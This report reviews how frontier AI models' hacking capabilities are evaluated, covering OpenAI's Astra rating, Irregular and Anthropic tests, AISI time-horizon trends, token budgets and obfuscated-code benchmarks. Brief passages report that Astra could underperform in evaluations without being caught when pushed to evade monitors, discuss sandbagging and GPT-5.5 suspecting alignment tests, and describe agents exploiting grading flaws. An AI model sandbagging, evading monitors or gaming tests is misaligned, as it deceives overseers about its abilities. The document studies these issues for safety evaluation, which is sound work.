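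The strongest support for the Critical rating came from tests in which experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened and widely used, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents and search the web. The experts checked its results and watched for safety problems but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

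Astra had the source code of both targets. It also had a disassembler, but the published account doesn't show whether Astra used it. The rating is therefore based mainly on attacks against familiar kinds of code, and SRE-Bench adds evidence that Astra can read compiled programs.

### Irregular's results on real software and hardware

Irregular, the security company whose challenges Reflection used for Beam, tested Astra too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three groups of tests:

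| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 59% | 27% |
| Short challenges: simulated network attacks | 100% | 94% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Short challenges: evasion | 52% | 51% |
| Real targets, predicted easy | 63% | 14% |
| Real targets, predicted medium | 30% | 15% |
| Real targets, predicted hard | 39% | 17% |
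| Real targets, predicted elite | 0% | 0% |

The long scenarios require a model to plan an attack, carry it through many stages and recover from setbacks. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It succeeded every time on two of the three types of short challenge, so those two can't measure any further improvement. But Astra was no better than Sol at evasion.

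The real targets are current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol did slightly better on the "hard" ones than on the "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". Experienced testers therefore can't reliably predict which tasks a model will find difficult. An evaluator could likewise be wrong about whether a custom format will defeat a model.

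Irregular doesn't publish separate results for targets with and without source code. It describes one case in which Astra had to reverse-engineer software on an up-to-date mobile device. Astra studied the relevant system components and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. It tested the flaw on its own databases before using it on the target message. This shows that Astra can go from reading compiled software to attacking it, but one success doesn't show how often it can do so.

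Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. In Irregular's example of a browser attack, the content sandbox was switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. The two companies' set-ups differed, though, as OpenAI gave Astra web access, source code and dozens of helpers, whereas Irregular reported working without public internet access. The targets may also have differed, but neither company names them.

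OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the company's account of the expert tests describes only two. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra below Critical. For a model this close to the threshold, how the tests are run may matter more than whether they include unfamiliar code.

### How Anthropic separates binaries from source code

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two risk tiers Anthropic uses for cybersecurity. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself, develop new attack methods and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but noted that the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

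The card reports four capability tests, all of them on open-source software. Two are ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In the other two, models attack flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, or look for flaws in 228 open-source projects and try to exploit them. These two tests show a difference between finding flaws and exploiting them:

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
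| Open-source projects: attempts that found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Open-source projects: top scores for exploiting a flaw | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox: working attacks in 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |

All three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at turning them into attacks. If the assessment had measured only discovery, the models would have scored about the same. The ability to read unfamiliar code helps especially with discovery, because an attacker has to understand a program before finding a flaw in it. It may help less with the later steps, where the strongest models here differed.

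Anthropic's safeguards let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code for any user but block the same request for a compiled program. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while someone who has only the binary is more likely to be an attacker. It acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons to search binaries. Malware analysts, who rarely get source code, are one example.

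Anthropic tested the safeguards by having a language model sort samples of real requests into categories, then measuring how many requests its filters blocked in each. This test shows whether Fable refuses to search a binary, but not how well Mythos would search one. The card contains no capability score for binaries, although Mythos 5.1 was later tested on SRE-Bench without safeguards.

The card also helps explain Fable's near-zero score on the protected programs in SRE-Bench. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. Anthropic reports that its filters triggered consistently in all its hacking tests, so it considers Fable's hacking ability nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that a weaker model did some of Fable's work on SRE-Bench.

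Anthropic published evidence on closed-source software for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the model's system card, which reports that the model found unknown flaws in both open-source and closed-source programs. Anthropic discussed reverse engineering separately from open-source work in an April 2026 blog post. The company restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. The closed-source results may have contributed to that decision, but the open-source results also supported it.

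### How long a task can a model complete?

The UK institute AISI compares models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how it does this:

1. Researchers estimate how long an expert would need for each task. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgment for the rest.
2. They run the models on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
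3. From the success rates, they estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is its time horizon.
4. They fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The curve gives a doubling time, which predicts the horizon t months later if the trend continues:

later horizon = current horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

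In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. The February estimate covers progress since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AISI doesn't state the starting point of the earlier estimate, so part of the revision may come from looking at a different period.

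The newer figure doesn't depend much on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research organisation METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend predicted.

By that point, the test was nearly too easy to measure these models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

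The tasks include reverse engineering, but AISI doesn't give a separate time horizon for it. Adding unfamiliar formats could move the estimate in either direction, depending on whether they hinder the model more than they hinder a person. Suppose an expert needs one hour to analyze an ordinary program and six hours for a version in custom bytecode. The second version would be evidence of a longer time horizon if a model solved both equally often, and of a shorter one if the model failed only on the second.

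After first assessing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version with the same name, and this version completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. A pre-release score may therefore come from a weaker version than the one people end up using.

### Which decisions could have changed?

An underestimate changes a rating only if it is large enough to move the model across a threshold. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of them in unfamiliar formats, and a pass mark of 60. The table shows three models that fail all 20, and how they would score if they did as well on those as on the ordinary tasks:

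| Ordinary tasks solved, of 80 | Score now | Score without the difficulty | Would the rating change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 40 | no |
| 56 | 56 | 70 | yes |
| 76 | 76 | 95 | no |

Only the middle model gets a different rating. Actual decisions are less mechanical, because OpenAI has a group of senior staff weigh all the evidence. Its system card for Astra gives numerical thresholds for several biology tests but none for hacking.

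Astra resembles the third model in the table. It had already reached OpenAI's highest level through attacks on ordinary software, so better results on custom bytecode couldn't have raised its rating.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and the model was probably too far below Critical for unfamiliar formats to affect that rating. It broke into only one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench and scored 5.5% on recent V8 flaws, even though it had the source code. Working from a binary is usually harder, so a model that can't attack a program with the source code is unlikely to succeed without it.

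That argument doesn't hold for some proprietary products, which get much less scrutiny than browsers and operating-system kernels. A model that can't break into Chrome might still find an easy flaw in an industrial device if it could read the device's software. One of OpenAI's catastrophe scenarios is an attack on industrial control systems, but the system card doesn't report a separate score for such devices. Tests on well-defended open-source software could therefore miss a danger from models that can read unusual formats.

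Mythos 5.1 was nearer to a threshold. Better results on binaries might have strengthened the case for Tier 2, but they wouldn't have settled it. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in closed-source software, but wrote in September that it had yet to see "novel offensive capability". It evidently means more by that phrase than finding such flaws. Anthropic had already added strict safeguards for general users, which are the more important part of the decision, so a higher tier might have changed little for the public.

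A higher tier could have affected who gets access to Mythos itself. In September, the Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users looser safeguards, didn't yet include Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity work (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Underestimating the model's ability matters more as more people get access to the less restricted version.

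Different test results could more plausibly have changed the decision about safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic judged it much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5 and therefore gave it weaker safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the September tests, Sonnet 5's filters failed to catch all the requests to find flaws in binaries. If its hacking tests had underestimated its skill with binaries, people could have used that skill where the filters were weakest. There is no published evidence that this happened, but a test on binaries would have been especially useful for this model.

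Some developers rely less on any single score by preparing for a higher one. OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Under that policy, a low score on unfamiliar code wouldn't be enough to remove the safeguards. Similarly, Anthropic ranked Opus 5's hacking ability below Mythos 5's but gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let Opus 5 users search source code for flaws.

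Underestimates matter most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that finds its hosted model is more dangerous than it thought can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but it can't do either for copies people already have. Users can also give a downloaded model a better harness or train it further. After a short round of additional training, Qwen3-8B got nearly all of one set of FORM calculations right, so a low score on an unfamiliar language may soon rise with training. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by calling for tests with additional training if the company plans to release the weights.

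A developer should be careful about using a model's failures on custom formats to justify a low rating. If the model is just below a threshold, the developer should find out whether a manual, some example code or a little training removes the difficulty. If the model is far below the threshold on ordinary code too, these tests are unlikely to affect the decision.

### Has a rating ever gone up?

Astra is the closest documented case, because OpenAI had not ruled out the Critical level in August and then confirmed it in September. OpenAI attributed the change to additional evidence and evaluations, and highlighted attacks on a browser, an operating system and V8. But the August statement was a provisional warning, not a lower rating that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI also reached its conclusion before release, and nothing in its explanation suggests that unfamiliar formats contributed.

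In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. This estimate concerns what the models might do without being asked, not how skilled they are at hacking.

AISI came closer to correcting an underestimate of ability when it shortened its estimate of the doubling time and recorded better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. However, AISI was measuring progress, not assigning a risk category, and a newer version can score higher even if the earlier score was accurate.

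No developer appears to have publicly raised a released model's hacking rating because it did better than expected on binaries, obfuscated code or an undocumented format. This is only weak evidence that the ratings were right, because developers mostly publish tests of new models, and a stronger model has often replaced an old one by the time someone finds a better way to use it. A missed ability could also be hard to detect if the model hid it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught. This shows that a deliberately low score could escape notice, but it does not show that any of Astra's hacking scores were deliberately low, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

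## How published evaluations deal with unfamiliar formats

Most pre-release hacking tests use familiar code. Researchers who want to know how models handle unfamiliar code have to design tests that rule out several misleading explanations for a score, and each precaution has a drawback.

### Unpublished material

A model can't recognize a program it has never seen. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping a test's questions or answers private to reduce contamination. AISI and Irregular both use private hacking tasks, and SRE-Bench keeps all its programs private.

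It isn't always clear whether an evaluation's material is new. CREBench uses 48 encryption algorithms that its researchers wrote from scratch, but Spence and colleagues describe 39 of the 48 programs as slight modifications of open-source projects. The two accounts may be compatible, because a new version of a published cipher is new code with a familiar design.

Describing a private test can give away its contents. Before publishing their paper, Spence and colleagues had a small model try to reconstruct its details from the programs, to make sure the paper revealed nothing an agent couldn't easily find. They also replaced the names of critical algorithms with those of similar ones, so readers can't take every technical detail literally.

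The biggest cost is labour. SRE-Bench's 5,000 expert hours come to more than 260 per program, including the graders and protections.

### The same task in familiar and altered form

Testing a model on a new program prevents it from recognizing the code, but doesn't show how much recognition would have helped. Measuring that requires the same task in two forms. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites a challenge's code without changing what it does, and applied it to 16 Python challenges from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode. The attack that solves the original challenge also solves every altered version.

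They made 23 altered versions of each challenge and tested nine models from 2025, some of them at two reasoning settings, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration had five runs per version. An agent could run code, submit up to three answers and use up to 200,000 tokens per run. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded:

| Version of the code | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
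| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant branches added | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions added | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition combined | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four kinds of addition | 55.7% |
| Processed with an off-the-shelf obfuscator | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference, so the models didn't depend on helpful names. They may still have recognized some challenges by their structure, which renaming leaves intact.

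The averages understate how much the obfuscator hindered the models. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied program, and the models solved these in almost any form. If they solved them every time, those three add about 19 percentage points to each average, and the success rate with the obfuscator on the other 13 challenges was only about 12%.

But most of the failures don't show that the models were unable to solve the altered challenges. The agent reached the token limit in 97.9% of failed runs and submitted three wrong answers in only 1.1%. Honarvar and colleagues had set the limit well above what the original challenges needed, but the combined additions nearly doubled the number of commands that agents ran, from 4,440 to 8,776, as they searched for the relevant code among the clutter. This made the limit tight for the altered challenges. One agent eventually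 fixed a mistake in its script for unpacking obfuscated code, but by then it had too few tokens left to finish.

A larger token budget would probably have raised the scores, but the researchers didn't test one, so we don't know by how much. Reasoning also uses tokens from this budget, leaving fewer for other work, which may explain why more reasoning made little difference here but raised Sol's score roughly tenfold on SRE-Bench.

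Altering a task can also break it. Honarvar and colleagues guarded against this by running a known solution on every version. They excluded some challenges because the supplied solution was faulty or couldn't be run automatically. They also left out challenges that older models couldn't solve, since a score near zero has little room to fall. As a result, the study covers only fairly easy tasks. It also doesn't test unfamiliar languages, because the altered code is still Python.

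### Tools that run the code

A test without tools can badly underestimate a model, as the jump from 1.9% to 99.7% on the esoteric languages showed. The choice of harness also affects results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in simulated network attacks when its harness used compaction, condensing earlier parts of a long session to keep the important information available. Compaction could matter even more for an undocumented bytecode, where an agent has to remember the rules it has worked out.

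OpenAI recommends choosing a harness to suit the claim being made. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably put together. To compare two models, they should give both the same set-up or choose a fixed group of set-ups in advance. Results from the strongest set-up reflect both the model and the harness, so they can't show which model is better, while shared set-ups may understate what both models can do. OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents, which might favour OpenAI's models.

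Evaluators also have to decide when to stop improving the set-up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among AI developers, bases this decision on what realistic attackers could achieve with their resources. It distinguishes between easily fixed problems (such as a poor prompt), limitations that some attackers could overcome, and fundamental limitations. It also advises leaving a margin for better techniques that people may discover after release.

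According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that better elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the computation. AISI's checklist includes running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and recording attempts that didn't help.

The international network also warns of overfitting, which means tuning the set-up so closely to a test that the score overstates the model's general ability. The library of Brainfuck routines that Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents carries this risk because it came from work on the same problems.

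### How much computation is enough?

Evaluators used to have good reason to stop runs early. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving far below their token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change for hacking tasks with models released in November 2025. In tests by AISI and Irregular, recent models benefited from token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

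A simple calculation shows whether a score is still rising when the test ends. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, the gain is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The paper treats a curve as nearly flat if the gain is below one point. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still gaining more than one point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens, so their highest scores were lower bounds.

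The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability as roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI. The trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

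The same work suggests why unfamiliar formats might need larger budgets. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew with the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If a custom bytecode raised an expert's time from one hour to six, an agent would need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens by this rule. A token limit just high enough for the ordinary program would stop the agent long before it finished the bytecode version. This estimate is rough because AISI compared different tasks, not two versions of the same task, and the results varied a lot around the trend.

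Using more tokens doesn't always lead to better results. In *Beyond Success Rate*'s test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

Large token budgets are affordable for a single run. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. But at that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model, and testing more models, harnesses or altered versions would multiply the cost.

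AISI and Irregular also calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is usually high when the limit is so low that few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once most of the additional spending goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. Finding the limit with the lowest cost per success helps evaluators avoid waste, but the model's success rate may keep rising beyond that limit.

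### An example with two budgets

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator gives a model a set of familiar tasks and altered versions of the same tasks, first with a small budget and then with a large one:

| | Familiar tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Large budget | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

An evaluator who saw only the small-budget results would probably conclude that the model relies heavily on familiar code. They might suspect that it had memorized some of the tasks, and might tell a developer that an unusual format protects software considerably.

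Someone who saw only the large-budget results would conclude that the model can handle most of the altered tasks. Together, the two rows suggest that the alterations mainly make the tasks more expensive, which may not deter a well-funded attacker.

The first column could also mislead an evaluator who uses only familiar tasks to check whether the budget is large enough. They would see the score rise from 80% to 85% and might reasonably decide that more computation isn't worthwhile, missing the 45-point rise on the altered tasks.

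The remaining difference of 10 points could mean that the model still benefits from familiarity, or that even the large budget is too small for the altered tasks. If the large budget is 16 times the small one, or four doublings, the altered score rises by an average of 11.25 points per doubling and the familiar score by 1.25. At those rates, both would reach 86.25% after one more doubling. But scores often level off, so only another test could settle the question.

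Honarvar and colleagues published the equivalent of the first row, with 98% on the originals and 64% on the versions with combined additions. Given how many runs hit the limit, a second row might look quite different.

### Refusals and deliberate failures

If a model refuses a task, the test doesn't show whether the model could have done it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep a version of the model with fewer restrictions for testing, because attackers may find ways around the normal safeguards. OpenAI wants reports to state how many results were affected by refusals. SRE-Bench similarly lists the number of graded runs for each model.

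Refusals can be especially misleading when an evaluation compares formats. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 are stricter with compiled programs than with source code, so a test that gave the public model both versions of a program would measure the filters as well as the model's skill. Removing the safeguards solves this problem, but the unrestricted model is more dangerous if misused.

A model could also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might lead to restrictions on its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring.

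### Repeated attempts

A single run may fail because of one unlucky early decision, so evaluators often run each task several times. They must then choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the two on five sets of tasks outside hacking. On Terminal-Bench, splitting 10 million tokens among ten attempts gave a 72.0% chance of at least one success, compared with 65.7% for one long attempt. But the ten attempts did better only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because with less, each attempt was too short to get far.

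Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts, and some did worse. Splitting may hurt even more when an agent must first work out a format, because each new attempt starts from scratch. Consistent with this, Sol solved far more SRE-Bench binaries with one attempt at maximum effort than with four at medium effort.

Telling the model whether an answer is right can also raise its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 percentage points when it learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 when it didn't. The hacking tests in the same paper always gave this feedback, which an analyst trying to explain an unknown program wouldn't have.

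### Audits for shortcuts

An agent that finds a leaked answer or exploits a flaw in the grading gets a score it hasn't earned. When METR tested GPT-5.4 on software tasks, the initial results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed successes that came from exploiting the test.

SRE-Bench looked for shortcuts before the final tests. Reviewing runs afterwards can catch unexpected problems, but it takes many hours and requires judgment about which shortcuts a real attacker could use. Guessing a weak password may be a legitimate solution in one test and a flaw in another. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to explain which successes they disallowed and how much this changed the result.

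### Objections to private and altered tests

Outsiders can't check private tests, even when they can submit models for scoring, as with SRE-Bench. Honarvar and colleagues instead offer their tool and data for use in later evaluations. Other researchers can create new versions of a challenge and check that the known solution still works. However, the original challenges are public, so models may have seen them.

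A second objection is that a new format may simply be harder, in which case a low score is weak evidence that unfamiliarity caused the failure. Comparing two versions of the same task helps, but the versions usually differ in more than one way. Redundant loops, for example, make code longer as well as stranger. Renaming is a better test because it leaves the structure alone, and it lowered the average score by less than one point. Spence and colleagues similarly found that two models easily solved a small program that was completely new. Neither result supports the idea that newness alone makes a model fail. But neither involved an unfamiliar instruction set, where it is much harder to separate the format's difficulty from the model's lack of experience with it.

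Expert time is also scarce, and automatic rewriting takes far less of it than writing new programs. It turned 16 challenges into 384 versions, but these still contain only 16 underlying problems, so they are better for measuring how sensitive a model is to changes than for covering more kinds of hacking. Spence and colleagues argue that low-effort changes can't replace original programs, because their modified version of gzip remained easy.

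A format doesn't stay unfamiliar once a test has made it public, because future models may train on the tasks, the solutions or discussions of both. Evaluators can delay this by keeping the test private, or they can replace old material, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench around recent flaws. Each replacement makes scores harder to compare over time unless the evaluator also runs older models on the new tasks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting how long an assessment stays valid and scheduling a reassessment, since better tools and prompts can make a result out of date even if the test never leaks.
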